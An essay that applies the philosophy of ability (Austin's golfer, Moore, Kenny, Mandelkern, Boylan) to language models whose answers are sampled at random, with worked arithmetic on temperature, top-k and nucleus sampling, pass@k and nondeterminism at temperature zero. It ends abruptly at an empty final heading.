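# Chancy success and the philosophy of ability, applied to sampled language models

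## How a language model is sampled, and what kinds of ability there are

The philosophy of ability studies what makes it true that someone can do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. People keep such powers when they are not using them, so a person whose arm hangs at her side can still raise it. It is harder to say whether someone has an ability when success depends partly on chance. The best-known human example is J. L. Austin's golfer, who misses a short putt that he could have holed. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a newer example. They usually generate words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong answer on the next.

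Suppose that a model attempts the same mathematics problem many times, with the same prompt and settings, so that only the random choices differ between attempts. Each complete answer sampled in this way is a draw. On average one draw in fifty is correct, so the model's success chance on this problem, meaning the probability that a draw is correct, is p = 0.02. A generous evaluator concludes that the model can solve the problem, because it produces correct solutions without being given the answer in the prompt, and anyone who can check answers can keep drawing until a correct one appears. A strict evaluator concludes that it cannot, because someone who asks once has a 98% chance of getting a wrong answer, and few teachers would say that a student can do a sum she gets right one time in fifty. The evaluators already agree on the numbers, so more draws will not settle their dispute.

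### How a draw is made

A model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words out of a fixed vocabulary. For the text so far, it computes one score, or logit, for every token in that vocabulary. A sampling program then divides each score by a number called the temperature, T, and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the formula, which in slightly different notation is

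P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model computes fresh scores for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until a token that marks the end of the answer comes up or the text reaches a length limit.

Lowering the temperature T shifts probability towards the top-scoring token, and raising it flattens the distribution. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 the top token's probability rises to 0.87 and the last token's falls to 0.02. At T = 2 the top token's probability is 0.51 and the last token's is 0.19. Whether a higher or lower temperature improves the chance of success depends on the problem.

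The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. The success chance is the sum of these probabilities over all correct answers. A success chance of 0.02 may therefore come almost entirely from one answer or from thousands of rare ones.

Computers usually make random choices with a generator that does ordinary arithmetic on a starting number, the seed. If the seed, model, prompt and settings are all fixed, the same draw should come out every time. In the one-in-fifty case, roughly one seed in fifty leads to a correct answer, and with such a seed the model would be right on every repetition. Repeatability is a little less certain in practice. Microsoft says in the documentation for its hosted models that it makes only a best effort at repeatable output when users set a seed.

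Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token at each step instead of choosing one at random. This is the limit of the softmax rule as the temperature goes to zero. The chance of success is then either 0 or 1, and knowing that p = 0.02 under random sampling is not enough to determine which. On real servers, though, even greedy output can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, described 1,000 runs of one model at temperature zero with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the number of requests a server handles together varies, which changes the order in which the server adds numbers and therefore the rounding.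 When the company replaced the routines responsible, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Softmax gives every token some probability, however small, so in principle any string of tokens is a possible answer. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the long tail of unlikely tokens for much incoherent text, and two common methods cut it off:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, sets the rest to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.
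- Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen threshold, then rescales in the same way. The set grows when many continuations are plausible and shrinks when only a few are.

With the three tokens above at T = 1, top-k sampling with k = 2 and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 both remove the last token and leave the others at about 0.73 and 0.27. Programmers call the nucleus threshold "top-p", but this p is unrelated to the success chance p, and the k in top-k is not a number of draws. The cut-off matters to the evaluators' dispute because it can reduce a small p to exactly zero, which happens if every correct solution includes a token that the method removes.

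Users may not be able to change the sampling settings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k value a user sends.

### One draw and many draws

Researchers have two standard ways of reporting results that vary from draw to draw. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k draws succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to measure Codex, an OpenAI model that writes short programs. All-k success, written pass^k, is the probability that all k draws succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of models on jobs such as customer service, introduced this measure.

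For one problem and independent draws both follow from p. A draw fails with probability 1 − p, so k draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is whatever remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  
all-k success = p^k

In the one-in-fifty case, pass@50 is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 0.64. Fifty draws contain one correct answer on average, yet more than a third of batches of fifty contain none. It takes 35 draws to have a better than even chance of at least one correct answer, and 228 to have a 99 per cent chance. The chance that two draws are both correct is 1 in 2,500, and the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.02^50, or about 1 in 10^85.

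Success chances of this size occur in practice. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems on which the largest Codex model had success chances of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The table applies the two formulas to these chances and to the one-in-fifty case.

| Problem | p | pass@50 | All-50 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 0.9 | above 0.999 | 0.005 |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | above 0.999 | 3 × 10^−39 |
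| The one-in-fifty case | 0.02 | 0.64 | 1 × 10^−85 |
| Decode a string scrambled in groups of three letters | 0.005 | 0.22 | 9 × 10^−116 |

Either evaluator can take a preferred statistic too far. Someone who required fifty correct draws out of fifty would have to deny that Codex can add one to every number in a list. Pass@k can be too lenient, and the arithmetic doesn't determine the right k. For any p above zero, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, so someone who allowed unlimited draws would credit the model with almost every ability.

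The purpose of an evaluation does pick out one of the two measures, at least roughly. *τ-bench* links pass@k to discovering solutions in work such as programming, where good tests exist, and all-k success to jobs in which customers need the same correct treatment each time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends reporting both, and describes all-k success as a pessimistic bound on what a model is capable of. That wording leans towards the generous evaluator, because it treats all-k success as a bound on the capability rather than as the capability itself.

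Pass@k also requires a way to recognise the right answer when it appears. Chen and colleagues tested a further-trained version of Codex on 164 programming problems. A single draw solved 37.7 per cent of them. Drawing 100 times for each problem and using test programs to pick out a working answer solved 77.5 per cent. Without the test programs, choosing the draw with the highest average token log-probability solved 44.5 per cent. Most of the gain from repeated drawing thus depended on the checker, and the generous evaluator's "can" may describe the model together with its checker better than the model alone.

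Both formulas assume that draws are independent. This is reasonable when an evaluator resets everything between attempts and lets only the random choices vary. It fails if one attempt alters a database that the next attempt has to use, or if several draws share some hidden condition. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) finds that, with a shared condition, all-k success can only equal or exceed p^k. In an extreme case, a model gets every draw right on one day in fifty and every draw wrong on the other days. Its average success chance is still 0.02, but on a day chosen at random, pass@50 and all-50 success are both 0.02 as well. An evaluator who knew only the average could not distinguish this model from the one in the original case.

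### Kinds of ability

The evaluators may also mean different things by "can". Philosophers have identified several senses of the word as it applies to people, and distinguishing them removes some of the apparent disagreement.

A trained tennis player who is at the service line with a racket and a ball, and whom nothing prevents from serving, has the specific ability to serve, meaning she can do it there and then. If she is miles from any court and has no racket, she lacks that specific ability, but she still has the general ability to serve, since she has the training and has done it many times. "The model can solve this problem" is usually a claim about general ability, whereas a single draw is a particular occasion, like one serve. The 49 failures can't be explained by the lack of something like a racket or ball, because the prompt and settings are the same on those draws as on the one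 that succeeds.

How strongly the draws support the general claim depends on how general and specific abilities are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two proposals. The first is that a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity to use it, so the draws are evidence of an underlying general ability. The second, which the philosopher John Maier has suggested, is that a general ability is simply a specific ability under a certain range of circumstances, so a tally of what happens across occasions comes much closer to describing the ability itself.

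Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was, in one sense, able to roll a six, since she did it. Alfred Mele calls this simple ability. He distinguishes it from intentional ability, which requires some control over the result, and she has none. Philosophers disagree about how much control is enough, and Matthew Mandelkern has recently objected to the idea that "able" has the simple sense at all. If it does, the evaluators could both be right about a correct draw, one crediting the model with simple ability and the other withholding intentional ability. The chance of success doesn't show which kind of ability the model has. A six comes up with probability 0.17, the same as Codex's figure for adding up odd numbers, but tokens picked blindly would almost never form a working program.

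Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal constitution, from wide abilities, which also depend on the person's surroundings. A man can reach the top shelf in his own kitchen but not the higher one in his neighbour's, so his wide ability to reach the top shelf changes between kitchens. His narrow ability stays the same, and an exact physical duplicate of him would share it. Narrow ability also differs from general ability. For an hour or two after an injection numbs her hand, a pianist lacks the narrow ability to play, but she still has the general ability.

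The line between what is internal to a language model and what surrounds it is less obvious than it is for a man in a kitchen. The learned numbers that turn text into token scores look like the model's internal constitution. The prompt format, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the decoding rule look more like surroundings, which are usually called background conditions. But the learned numbers yield only scores, and there is no answer until a decoding rule uses those scores to choose tokens. A success chance of 0.02 therefore always belongs to a model under particular conditions.

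It is also unclear whether a language model has abilities in the philosophers' sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word for agents, so a glass has a disposition to break when struck but not an ability to break. If a language model is not an agent, then on this usage both evaluators should speak of its powers or dispositions instead of its abilities. Everyday speech is looser, and people say that warm air can hold more moisture than cold air. Philosophers who work on model evaluation have likewise applied analyses of human ability to language models while leaving open whether the models are agents. Some analyses are easy to apply, since one can ask how often a thing succeeds, or whether its success is possible, without assuming that it is an agent. Analyses that mention trying or control need more care, because applying them requires saying what would count as trying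 in a program that picks tokens.

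## Austin's golfer and the failed draw

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin put his golfer in a footnote to *Ifs and Cans*, a 1956 lecture to the British Academy about what people mean when they say they could have done something they did not do. A failed draw raises the same question, because someone may still want to say that the model could have got the answer right. Austin's main target was an analysis that the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore had proposed in *Ethics*.

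### Moore's proposal

Austin reports that Moore began by comparing two things he had not done. He could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning, but he certainly could not have run two miles in five. So in at least one sense people can do things they don't do. Determinists seem to deny this, since they hold that everything has a prior cause and that once the cause has occurred nothing else could have happened. Moore thought the two views might not conflict, because "I could have walked a mile" may simply mean "I should have walked a mile, if I had chosen", where "should" is the older first-person form of "would". A determinist can accept that sentence, since a different choice would have been a different cause.

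Austin objected that the "if" in "I can if I choose" is not causal. "If I run, I pant" implies that if I am not panting, I am not running, but it does not imply that I am panting. "I can if I choose" does not imply that if I can't, I don't choose to, but it does imply that I can, whether or not I choose to. Austin compared it with "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", which is true only if the biscuits are there whether you want them or not. He also objected to the step from "could" to "would", since a man who could shoot you if you were within range would not necessarily do so.

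These objections apply more to Moore's wording than to his idea, which could be revised to say that "someone could have done it" means "they would have succeeded if they had tried." Austin granted that this version had some plausibility, but he wrote the footnote about the golfer to show that it is also wrong.

### The missed putt

The golfer misses a very short putt and is angry with himself, because he could have holed it. Austin's argument has five steps:

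1. The golfer tried to hole the putt, and he missed.
2. It is therefore false that he would have holed it if he had tried.
3. He does not mean that he would have holed it in other conditions, such as on a smoother green. That may be true as well, but he is talking about "conditions as they precisely were".
4. What he does mean, that he could have holed it, may still be true.
5. So "could have" does not mean "would have, if he had tried".

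The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Austin supports with two remarks. One is that a golfer who tries and misses may still believe he could have holed the putt that time, and that "further experiments" may confirm his belief. Austin doesn't describe the experiments, but the obvious one is to put the ball back and putt again. If the golfer holes nineteen of the next twenty, the miss looks like a lapse.

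Austin reasons the same way elsewhere in the lecture about an example from the philosopher P. H. Nowell-Smith. A man read *Persuasion* in bed last night, and the question is whether he could have read *Emma* instead. If he read *Emma* the night before that and reads it again today, we conclude that he could have read it last night. Nowell-Smith required enough similar performances to rule out a fluke, and he also required that nothing prevented the man from reading it that night, such as not having a copy in the house. In both examples, the evidence that the man could have done something on a particular occasion comes from what he did on other occasions.

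Austin also remarked that, on the traditional view he found built into the word "can", a human ability is "inherently liable not to produce success, on occasion, and that for no reason". In *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, Storrs-Fox (2023) adds that some abilities are more liable to fail than others. He imagines Austin on the green with a professional called Bennett. Both can hole the putt, but Bennett's ability is less liable to fail, and only a perfect golfer's ability would never fail.

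Storrs-Fox cites Roderick Chisholm's 1964 review of Austin's collected papers, published in *Mind*, for a different objection to the conditional analysis, that someone may be unable even to try. A golfer might dread short putts so much that he cannot bring himself to swing. Perhaps he would hole the ball if he tried, but he cannot hole it. The conditional is then true of him even though he lacks the ability. Austin's golfer is the reverse case, because the conditional is false of him but, if Austin is right, he has the ability. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) is one of the later attempts to repair the conditional.

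### Was he able to hole it that time?

Austin anticipated the determinist's reply. If the golfer tried his hardest and missed, something must have made him miss, perhaps a tremor in the wrist or a bump on the green, and given that cause he could not have holed the putt. Austin answered that the belief that everything has an explanation is modern and does not fit the beliefs built into the word "can". But this is a point about language and doesn't show that the miss had no cause. Austin admitted at the end of the lecture that determinism might be true.

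Austin could have accepted that the failure had a cause and still denied that the cause removes the ability. Drawing on work by Chandra Sripada, Storrs-Fox describes how small errors in the processes behind an action can make a tennis player hit the ball slightly too hard and miss a serve. Some of these errors are due to randomness in the nervous system. They explain the fault but give no reason to think that she was unable to serve, because the same imperfect processes also produce her good serves.

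Another reply accepts the conditional analysis but limits it to specific ability, the ability a person has on a particular occasion. On this view, the golfer lacked the specific ability to hole the putt when he missed, as the conditional implies, but kept his general ability to sink putts like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1962 article by Don Locke for a version of this reply, and Honoré's *Can and Can't* (1964) for the distinction between the two kinds of ability. Storrs-Fox reports that Berofsky and White take this view of Austin's putt, and that Mele, Vihvelin and several others agree with Austin that the golfer was able to hole it on that occasion.

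Critics who claim that Austin's golfer was unable to hole the putt must explain what he lacked. Austin distinguished a "can" of ability, a "can" of opportunity and an "all-in" "can" for someone who has both here and now. A player who "could have smashed that lob, if he had been any good at the smash" had only the opportunity. The golfer had the skill as well as a club, a ball and a clear line, so he had both. The critics could answer that he lacked the success itself, but then "he was unable to hole it" only means that he missed. If they cite a hidden cause instead, they are relying on determinism.

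They have some support from ordinary judgements about chance. Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, describes a basketball player, Ginger, who makes 10 per cent of her free throws. He says that, intuitively, the chance that she can make a given free throw is also 10 per cent. If she could have the ability to make the shot and still miss it, that chance should be higher. The intuition is less clear for a very short putt. If asked beforehand whether a good golfer can hole one, most people would say yes without giving odds.

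People therefore still disagree about whether the golfer had the specific ability to hole that putt, but even those who say he could not have holed it that time agree that he has the general ability to hole putts of that kind.

### Drawing again

Suppose each draw from a model counts as an attempt, and the model is the one from the one-in-fifty case, whose success chance p is 0.02. One draw has failed. An evaluator can repeat the attempt under much more uniform conditions than Austin could in his further experiments. A golfer's second putt is never quite a repeat of the first, because he has seen how the ball rolls and he is annoyed. The evaluator can load the same weights (the model's learned numbers), send the same prompt at the same temperature, and be sure that nothing carries over from the first attempt. In a thousand further draws, she should see about twenty correct answers, give or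 take four or five.

She learns very little from the failed draw alone about whether the model can solve the problem at all. A failure is certain if p is zero and has a probability of 0.98 if p is 0.02, so it barely distinguishes the two. With p at 0.02, even a hundred failures in a row would happen 13 per cent of the time, and it takes 149 to bring that figure below 5 per cent. A single correct draw, however, rules out p = 0. Failures are stronger evidence against a high chance of success. With p at 0.9, one failure has a probability of one in ten, and three in a row one in a thousand. For the same reason, one missed putt should slightly lower anyone's opinion of a golfer's skill without suggesting that he can't putt.

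The thousand draws confirm a rate, but Austin made the stronger claim that he could have holed the putt *that time*. To infer this from the rate, the evaluator has to assume that the failed draw didn't differ from the later ones in any relevant way. Nobody can check that assumption for a golfer, but the evaluator can check it for a model, and will find one difference, the seed.

### Is the seed one of the conditions?

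A generator turns the seed into a series of numbers between 0 and 1. In one common method, the sampling program uses one of these numbers for each token. It lays the token probabilities end to end along a line of length 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. The three tokens in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so a number of 0.50 picks the first token, 0.70 the second and 0.95 the third. A wrong answer therefore has a complete explanation, which is that at one or more points the number picked a token that led to the error. Anyone with the seed and the same set-up can find those points.

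So the determinist's suspicion about the golfer is correct about the draw, and Austin's remark that an ability sometimes fails for no reason does not apply. If "conditions as they precisely were" include the seed, the draw would fail on every repetition, and the model could not have succeeded. If they exclude the seed, one repetition in fifty succeeds, and the model arguably could have succeeded.

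If the conditions included the seed, the model would be able to solve the problem on exactly the draws where it does solve it, and "it could have, but it didn't" would be false of every draw. Saying that the model can solve the problem would then add nothing to a list of its results. The same would be true of the golfer if the conditions included every nerve impulse and blade of grass.

The seed is also an odd thing to count towards an ability, because it contains no information about the problem or about what the model has learned. An operator could replace the random number generator with a physical source of noise. The chance of success would stay the same, but there would be no seed to hold fixed. It would be strange if changing the source of the random numbers made the model able to solve a problem it had just failed.

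Leaving out the seed doesn't require leaving out the other settings. The chance of success is an average over seeds, so picking a new seed at random doesn't change it, but changing the temperature usually does.

Some users do have a reason to include the seed. If a company's software always sends the same prompt with the same seed, and that seed leads to a wrong answer, the company doesn't benefit from the right answers that other seeds would produce. But this is only one way of running the model, and an evaluator who asks whether the model can solve the problem is normally asking about more than that.

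Even with the seed left out, "could have" may be too strong. Austin discussed another of Moore's examples, "The ship could have gone faster", which Moore took to mean that the ship would have gone faster if her officers had chosen. Austin pointed out that the officers do the choosing, not the ship. He suspected that "could", as opposed to "might", is justified here only because some person's free will is in question. "The model could have got it right" can likewise mean that the answer would have been right if the user had happened to pick another seed. But a die would also have shown a six if it had left the hand a little differently. The random choice of seed establishes only that the draw *might* have succeeded. To say that the model could have succeeded, in the sense that the golfer could have, we also need a reason to credit the successes to the model.

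### Failures at temperature zero

Failures under greedy decoding often don't repeat, even though they should, since greedy decoding uses no random numbers and so has no seed to vary. In the Thinking Machines experiment, 1,000 greedy runs produced 80 different texts, which showed that the wording can change. Other work from 2025 and 2026 has examined the cause and measured how it affects whether answers are right or wrong.

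As in that experiment, the cause is rounding that changes with the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which many models run. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each addition rounds back down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with finer steps, both orders give the same total.

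The order of addition depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch of requests the server handles together. A tiny difference in the scores matters only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show an example from two runs of the same question. In the first, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91, while in the second, "have" had 46.65 and "know" 46.64. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and everything after it could differ.

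Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four small models with greedy decoding under twelve set-ups, which varied the type of processor (two types), the number of processors (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
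|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a small difference has more room to grow. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the largest figure, 9.15 points, is nearly three problems. On MATH500 the same model's texts diverged somewhere on more than 90 per cent of the problems in BF16, against 2.2 per cent in FP32, yet its accuracy varied by only about one point. These figures compare different set-ups, so they don't show how much one unchanged machine would vary from run to run.

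A user who sends the same request twice usually cannot tell whether the set-up has changed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give different answers, because the request lands in a different batch each time. Setting a seed doesn't help, because a seed controls only the random choices. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. A greedy answer is therefore most likely to repeat when one token is far ahead at every step.

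Operators can remove most of this variation by running a model entirely in FP32, but this doubles the memory and time it needs. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4 per cent and used 34 per cent less memory than full FP32.

At temperature zero, the batch raises the same difficulty as the seed, because it is a hidden condition that can decide between success and failure but has nothing to do with the problem. It resembles a gust of wind across the green more than the seed does, since it comes from outside, from other users' requests. Someone who holds that every failure shows an inability on that occasion may have to say that a model was able to solve a problem in a batch of 8 and unable to a moment later in a batch of 16. That view is consistent, but it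 makes the model's specific ability depend on what other people happen to be asking.

Picking seeds at random gives a model a definite success chance. At temperature zero, the success chance depends instead on the batches, which vary with server traffic from hour to hour, so it means little unless the evaluator also reports how busy the server was.

### A longer putt

Austin's putt was very short, and the example depends on this more than the argument does. If the ball were sixty feet away, where the same golfer holes one putt in fifty, and he missed again, all five steps could be repeated word for word. He would still have tried and failed, and he would still be talking about conditions as they were. But hardly any golfer would be angry with himself over that miss, and "I could have holed it" now sounds like a grand way of saying that the ball might have gone in. Readers easily agree that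 he could have holed the very short putt because they infer from its length that he nearly always holes such putts.

A model that succeeds on one draw in fifty is like the golfer at sixty feet. The strict evaluator cannot cite its failed draws as proof that it can't solve the problem, because a failed attempt is compatible with a general ability. Austin doesn't support the generous evaluator either, since he doesn't say in his footnote how often a golfer must hole a putt before it is true that he can.

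## Ability as possibility, and whether one success is enough

The possibility account of ability, which is well established among logicians and linguists, fills the gap in Austin's footnote with the lowest requirement there could be. One possible success is enough, even if the agent never actually succeeds.

### What the account claims

On this account, S can do A if and only if S does A in at least one possible situation that matches the relevant facts. The context in which someone uses the word "can" determines which facts are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits David Lewis with introducing this version in 1976 and the linguist Angelika Kratzer with refining it. Kratzer's *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean* (1977) defines both words relative to a body of facts. Something must be so if it follows logically from those facts, and can be so if it is compatible with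 them.

In Lewis's example, an ape cannot speak Finnish, given the facts about its larynx and nervous system. An English speaker who has never studied Finnish can speak it, given only those facts about her body, but not if we also count her lack of training. Both claims about her are true because they depend on different lists of facts. A longer list can only take abilities away, since fewer situations match it. The account describes a person's general abilities if the list contains only lasting facts about her, and her specific abilities if it contains nearly everything about the present occasion.

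Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, objects that compatibility is too weak a condition for ability. He assumes that Lewis meant logical compatibility, and there is no logical contradiction in an ape with an ordinary larynx speaking Finnish, or in a person speaking a language she never learnt. A defender could also require compatibility with the laws of nature, which would probably rule out the ape. It is less clear that this would rule out the untrained speaker, who might babble a Finnish sentence by luck.

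For a language model, the possible situations are easier to list. If the relevant facts are the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings, the situations that match them are the draws the model could make. The model can solve a problem if at least one of those draws is correct, which means that p is above zero. By this standard, the one-in-fifty model can solve the problem, and so could a model that succeeded once in a billion draws. If the seed is also a relevant fact, only one draw matches, and the model can do only what it actually does. The strict evaluator wants to distinguish p = 0.02 from p = 0.9, and neither choice of relevant facts does that.

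### Why success implies ability

The account implies the success principle, the claim that whoever tries to do something and does it was able to do it on that occasion. This follows because every situation matches itself on any list of facts. So if a player hits the bullseye, she hits it in at least one matching situation, the actual one. Logicians write "A is possible" as ◇A, and this step as A → ◇A.

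Ordinary speech gives the principle some support. Mandelkern imagines a small child, Susie, who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. It sounds contradictory to say that Susie might try to hit the bullseye and succeed, but that she can't hit it. The success principle explains why: if you leave open that she will succeed, you must also leave open that she can. Boylan (*Abilities and Success*, 2019) adds an argument from hindsight. If a terrible player hits the bullseye by luck and says, "I hit it on that throw, so I was able to hit it on that throw", it is hard to disagree.

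Mandelkern credits Paolo Santorio with a rival explanation of the first piece of evidence. On this view, "can" presupposes that the outcome is under the person's control, much as "Liam will miss another rent payment" presupposes that he has missed one before. When a presupposition is false, the sentence and its denial both sound wrong. So "Susie can't hit it" may sound odd even if a lucky throw doesn't imply that she is able to hit it.

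### Kenny's darts and cards

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that ability is not any kind of possibility. In one of his examples, a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot repeat it. Kenny denied that this player has the ability to hit the bull. If he was right, doing something does not imply having the ability to do it, so A → ◇A is false of ability.

One answer is to move to a weaker logic. A → ◇A belongs to a system called T, which assumes that every situation matches itself. The system K drops that assumption. (T and K are names of logics here, not symbols for temperature and the number of draws.) A defender who adopts K might say that the relevant situations are normal throws, not freak ones, so the player hits the bull without being able to.

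Another answer is that Kenny was talking about general ability, since he objects that the darts player cannot repeat his success. Mandelkern expects everyone to agree that doing something once does not show that you can do it in general. He defends the success principle only for specific ability, and the darts player is a much weaker counterexample to this narrower principle.

Kenny's other example is harder to answer. A man with a shuffled pack of cards, face down, can pick out on request a card that is either red or black, because every card is one or the other. But he can't pick out a red card on request, and he can't pick out a black one on request either. The possibility account cannot allow this combination:

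1. Suppose that he can pick a red-or-black card.
2. Then there is a situation, matching the relevant facts, in which he picks a red-or-black card.
3. In that situation the card is red or it is black.
4. If it is red, he can pick a red card. If it is black, he can pick a black card.
5. So he can pick a red card or he can pick a black card, which is what Kenny denies.

The argument uses the principle ◇(A or B) → (◇A or ◇B), which is provable even in K, the weakest of the standard modal logics. It does not depend on the assumption that a situation matches itself, so dropping that assumption does not block it.

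In 1988, Mark Brown proposed a repair that keeps the possible situations but groups them into sets. S can do A if and only if S does A in every situation in some suitable set. For example, one set contains 52 situations, one for each card the man might draw. The card is red or black in all of them, so he can pick a red-or-black card. It is red in only 26 and black in only 26, so this set does not show that he can pick a red card or that he can pick a black one. The success principle also fails on Brown's account unless the actual situation counts as a suitable set by itself, as Boylan shows for accounts of this kind.

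The answer then depends on which sets are suitable. If the only suitable set for a sampled model contains every draw it could make with the same prompt and settings, the model can solve a problem only if p is 1. This is stricter than requiring fifty correct draws out of fifty. If each seed has its own set, the success principle holds again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recent accounts of this type require success that is reliable enough across nearby situations, so they need a standard for how reliable is enough.

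### Before the throw and after it

Boylan agrees with Kenny that success does not always show ability, but he wants to explain why it seems to. He imagines a fairly bad darts player who never misses the board but regularly hits the bottom half when he aims for the top and the top half when he aims for the bottom. Before throwing, the player knows he will hit one half or the other. If success implies ability, then either he can hit the top on this throw or he can hit the bottom on this throw. Boylan thinks even this claim does not seem true. The problem is worse if the board is divided into a million numbered regions. The player will certainly hit one of them, so there would have to be a particular region he can hit on this throw, which would be an incredible boast for such a player.

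Boylan's solution draws on an old puzzle about the future. If a ruler will toss a coin tonight to decide whether to fight at sea tomorrow, many philosophers hold that "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is neither true nor false today. Yet after the battle, people still say the prediction was right. Boylan treats "can" similarly. "He can hit the top" is true if some action open to the player would settle that he hits it, false if every such action would settle that he doesn't, and otherwise indeterminate. Before the throw, it is indeterminate for each half of the board whether he can hit it. Once the dart has landed in the top half, it is true that he was able to hit the top, so past success implies past ability.

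This fits Austin's golfer less well. If trying to hole the putt was the only relevant action open to him, then once he has missed, it is settled that trying does not lead to his holing it, so "he could have holed it" seems false.

Mandelkern keeps the success principle but rejects Kenny's verdict on the cards. In his version, Alice will draw a card at random at 3 pm, and she is trying for both colours because she needs a heart or a club to win. Kenny holds that "Alice can draw a red card at 3 pm" and "Alice can draw a black card at 3 pm" are both false. Mandelkern agrees that nobody should assert either sentence, but he thinks this is because each has only a 50 per cent chance of being true, and people don't normally assert things that are as likely to be false as true. On his view, one of the sentences is true, and nobody knows which until Alice turns over the card.

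The reply defends the success principle but not the possibility account. It is certain that Susie could possibly hit the bullseye, so on the possibility account it is certain that she can hit it. But the intuition about Ginger's free throws suggests that the chance that Susie can hit it on a given throw is only one in a thousand. Mandelkern uses judgements like this to argue for a conditional account of ability.

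Before a draw from the one-in-fifty model, "it can solve the problem this time" would be indeterminate on Boylan's view and 2 per cent likely on Mandelkern's. After a correct draw, both views imply that the model was able to solve it that time. The seed matters more on Boylan's view, which depends on the outcome being open. If an operator has already chosen the seed, the outcome is no longer open, so the claim is already true or false even though nobody has seen the answer.

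### Programs that could write anything

Philosophers who work on model evaluation have imagined a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and picks every token from the whole vocabulary with equal probability. Every text that its tokens can spell is a possible output. The possibility account therefore implies that UNIFORM can prove, in any language, any theorem with a proof that fits within its length limit, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

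With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance that UNIFORM writes one particular 20-token answer is 1 in 50,000^20, or about 10^−94. If a trillion different texts counted as correct, the chance would rise only to about 10^−82. A computer sampling a billion texts every second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10^26 draws and almost certainly found no correct text.

An evaluator can exclude UNIFORM by setting a budget. She then asks whether a correct answer is likely to appear within k draws, which is what pass@k measures, rather than whether one is possible at all. UNIFORM would have no noticeable chance of success within any practical budget. But a budget does not exclude a program that answers every question with a random whole number from 0 to 999. If the right answer is one of those numbers, the program's chance of giving it on each draw, p, is 0.001.

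| Program | p | pass@128 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFORM, one correct 20-token answer | 10^−94 | 10^−92 | 10^−91 |
| Guesser of integers from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| The one-in-fifty case | 0.02 | 0.92 | above 0.999 |

Real tests have answers like this. Every answer in the AIME, the American school competition that supplied the AIME'24 problems, is a whole number from 0 to 999. With 1,000 draws for each of the 30 problems, the guesser would get about 19 of them right at least once without reading any of them. Like Kenny's card-drawer, but with a thousand cards, it can always produce a number in the range but can't produce the right one on request.

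### Base models and trained models

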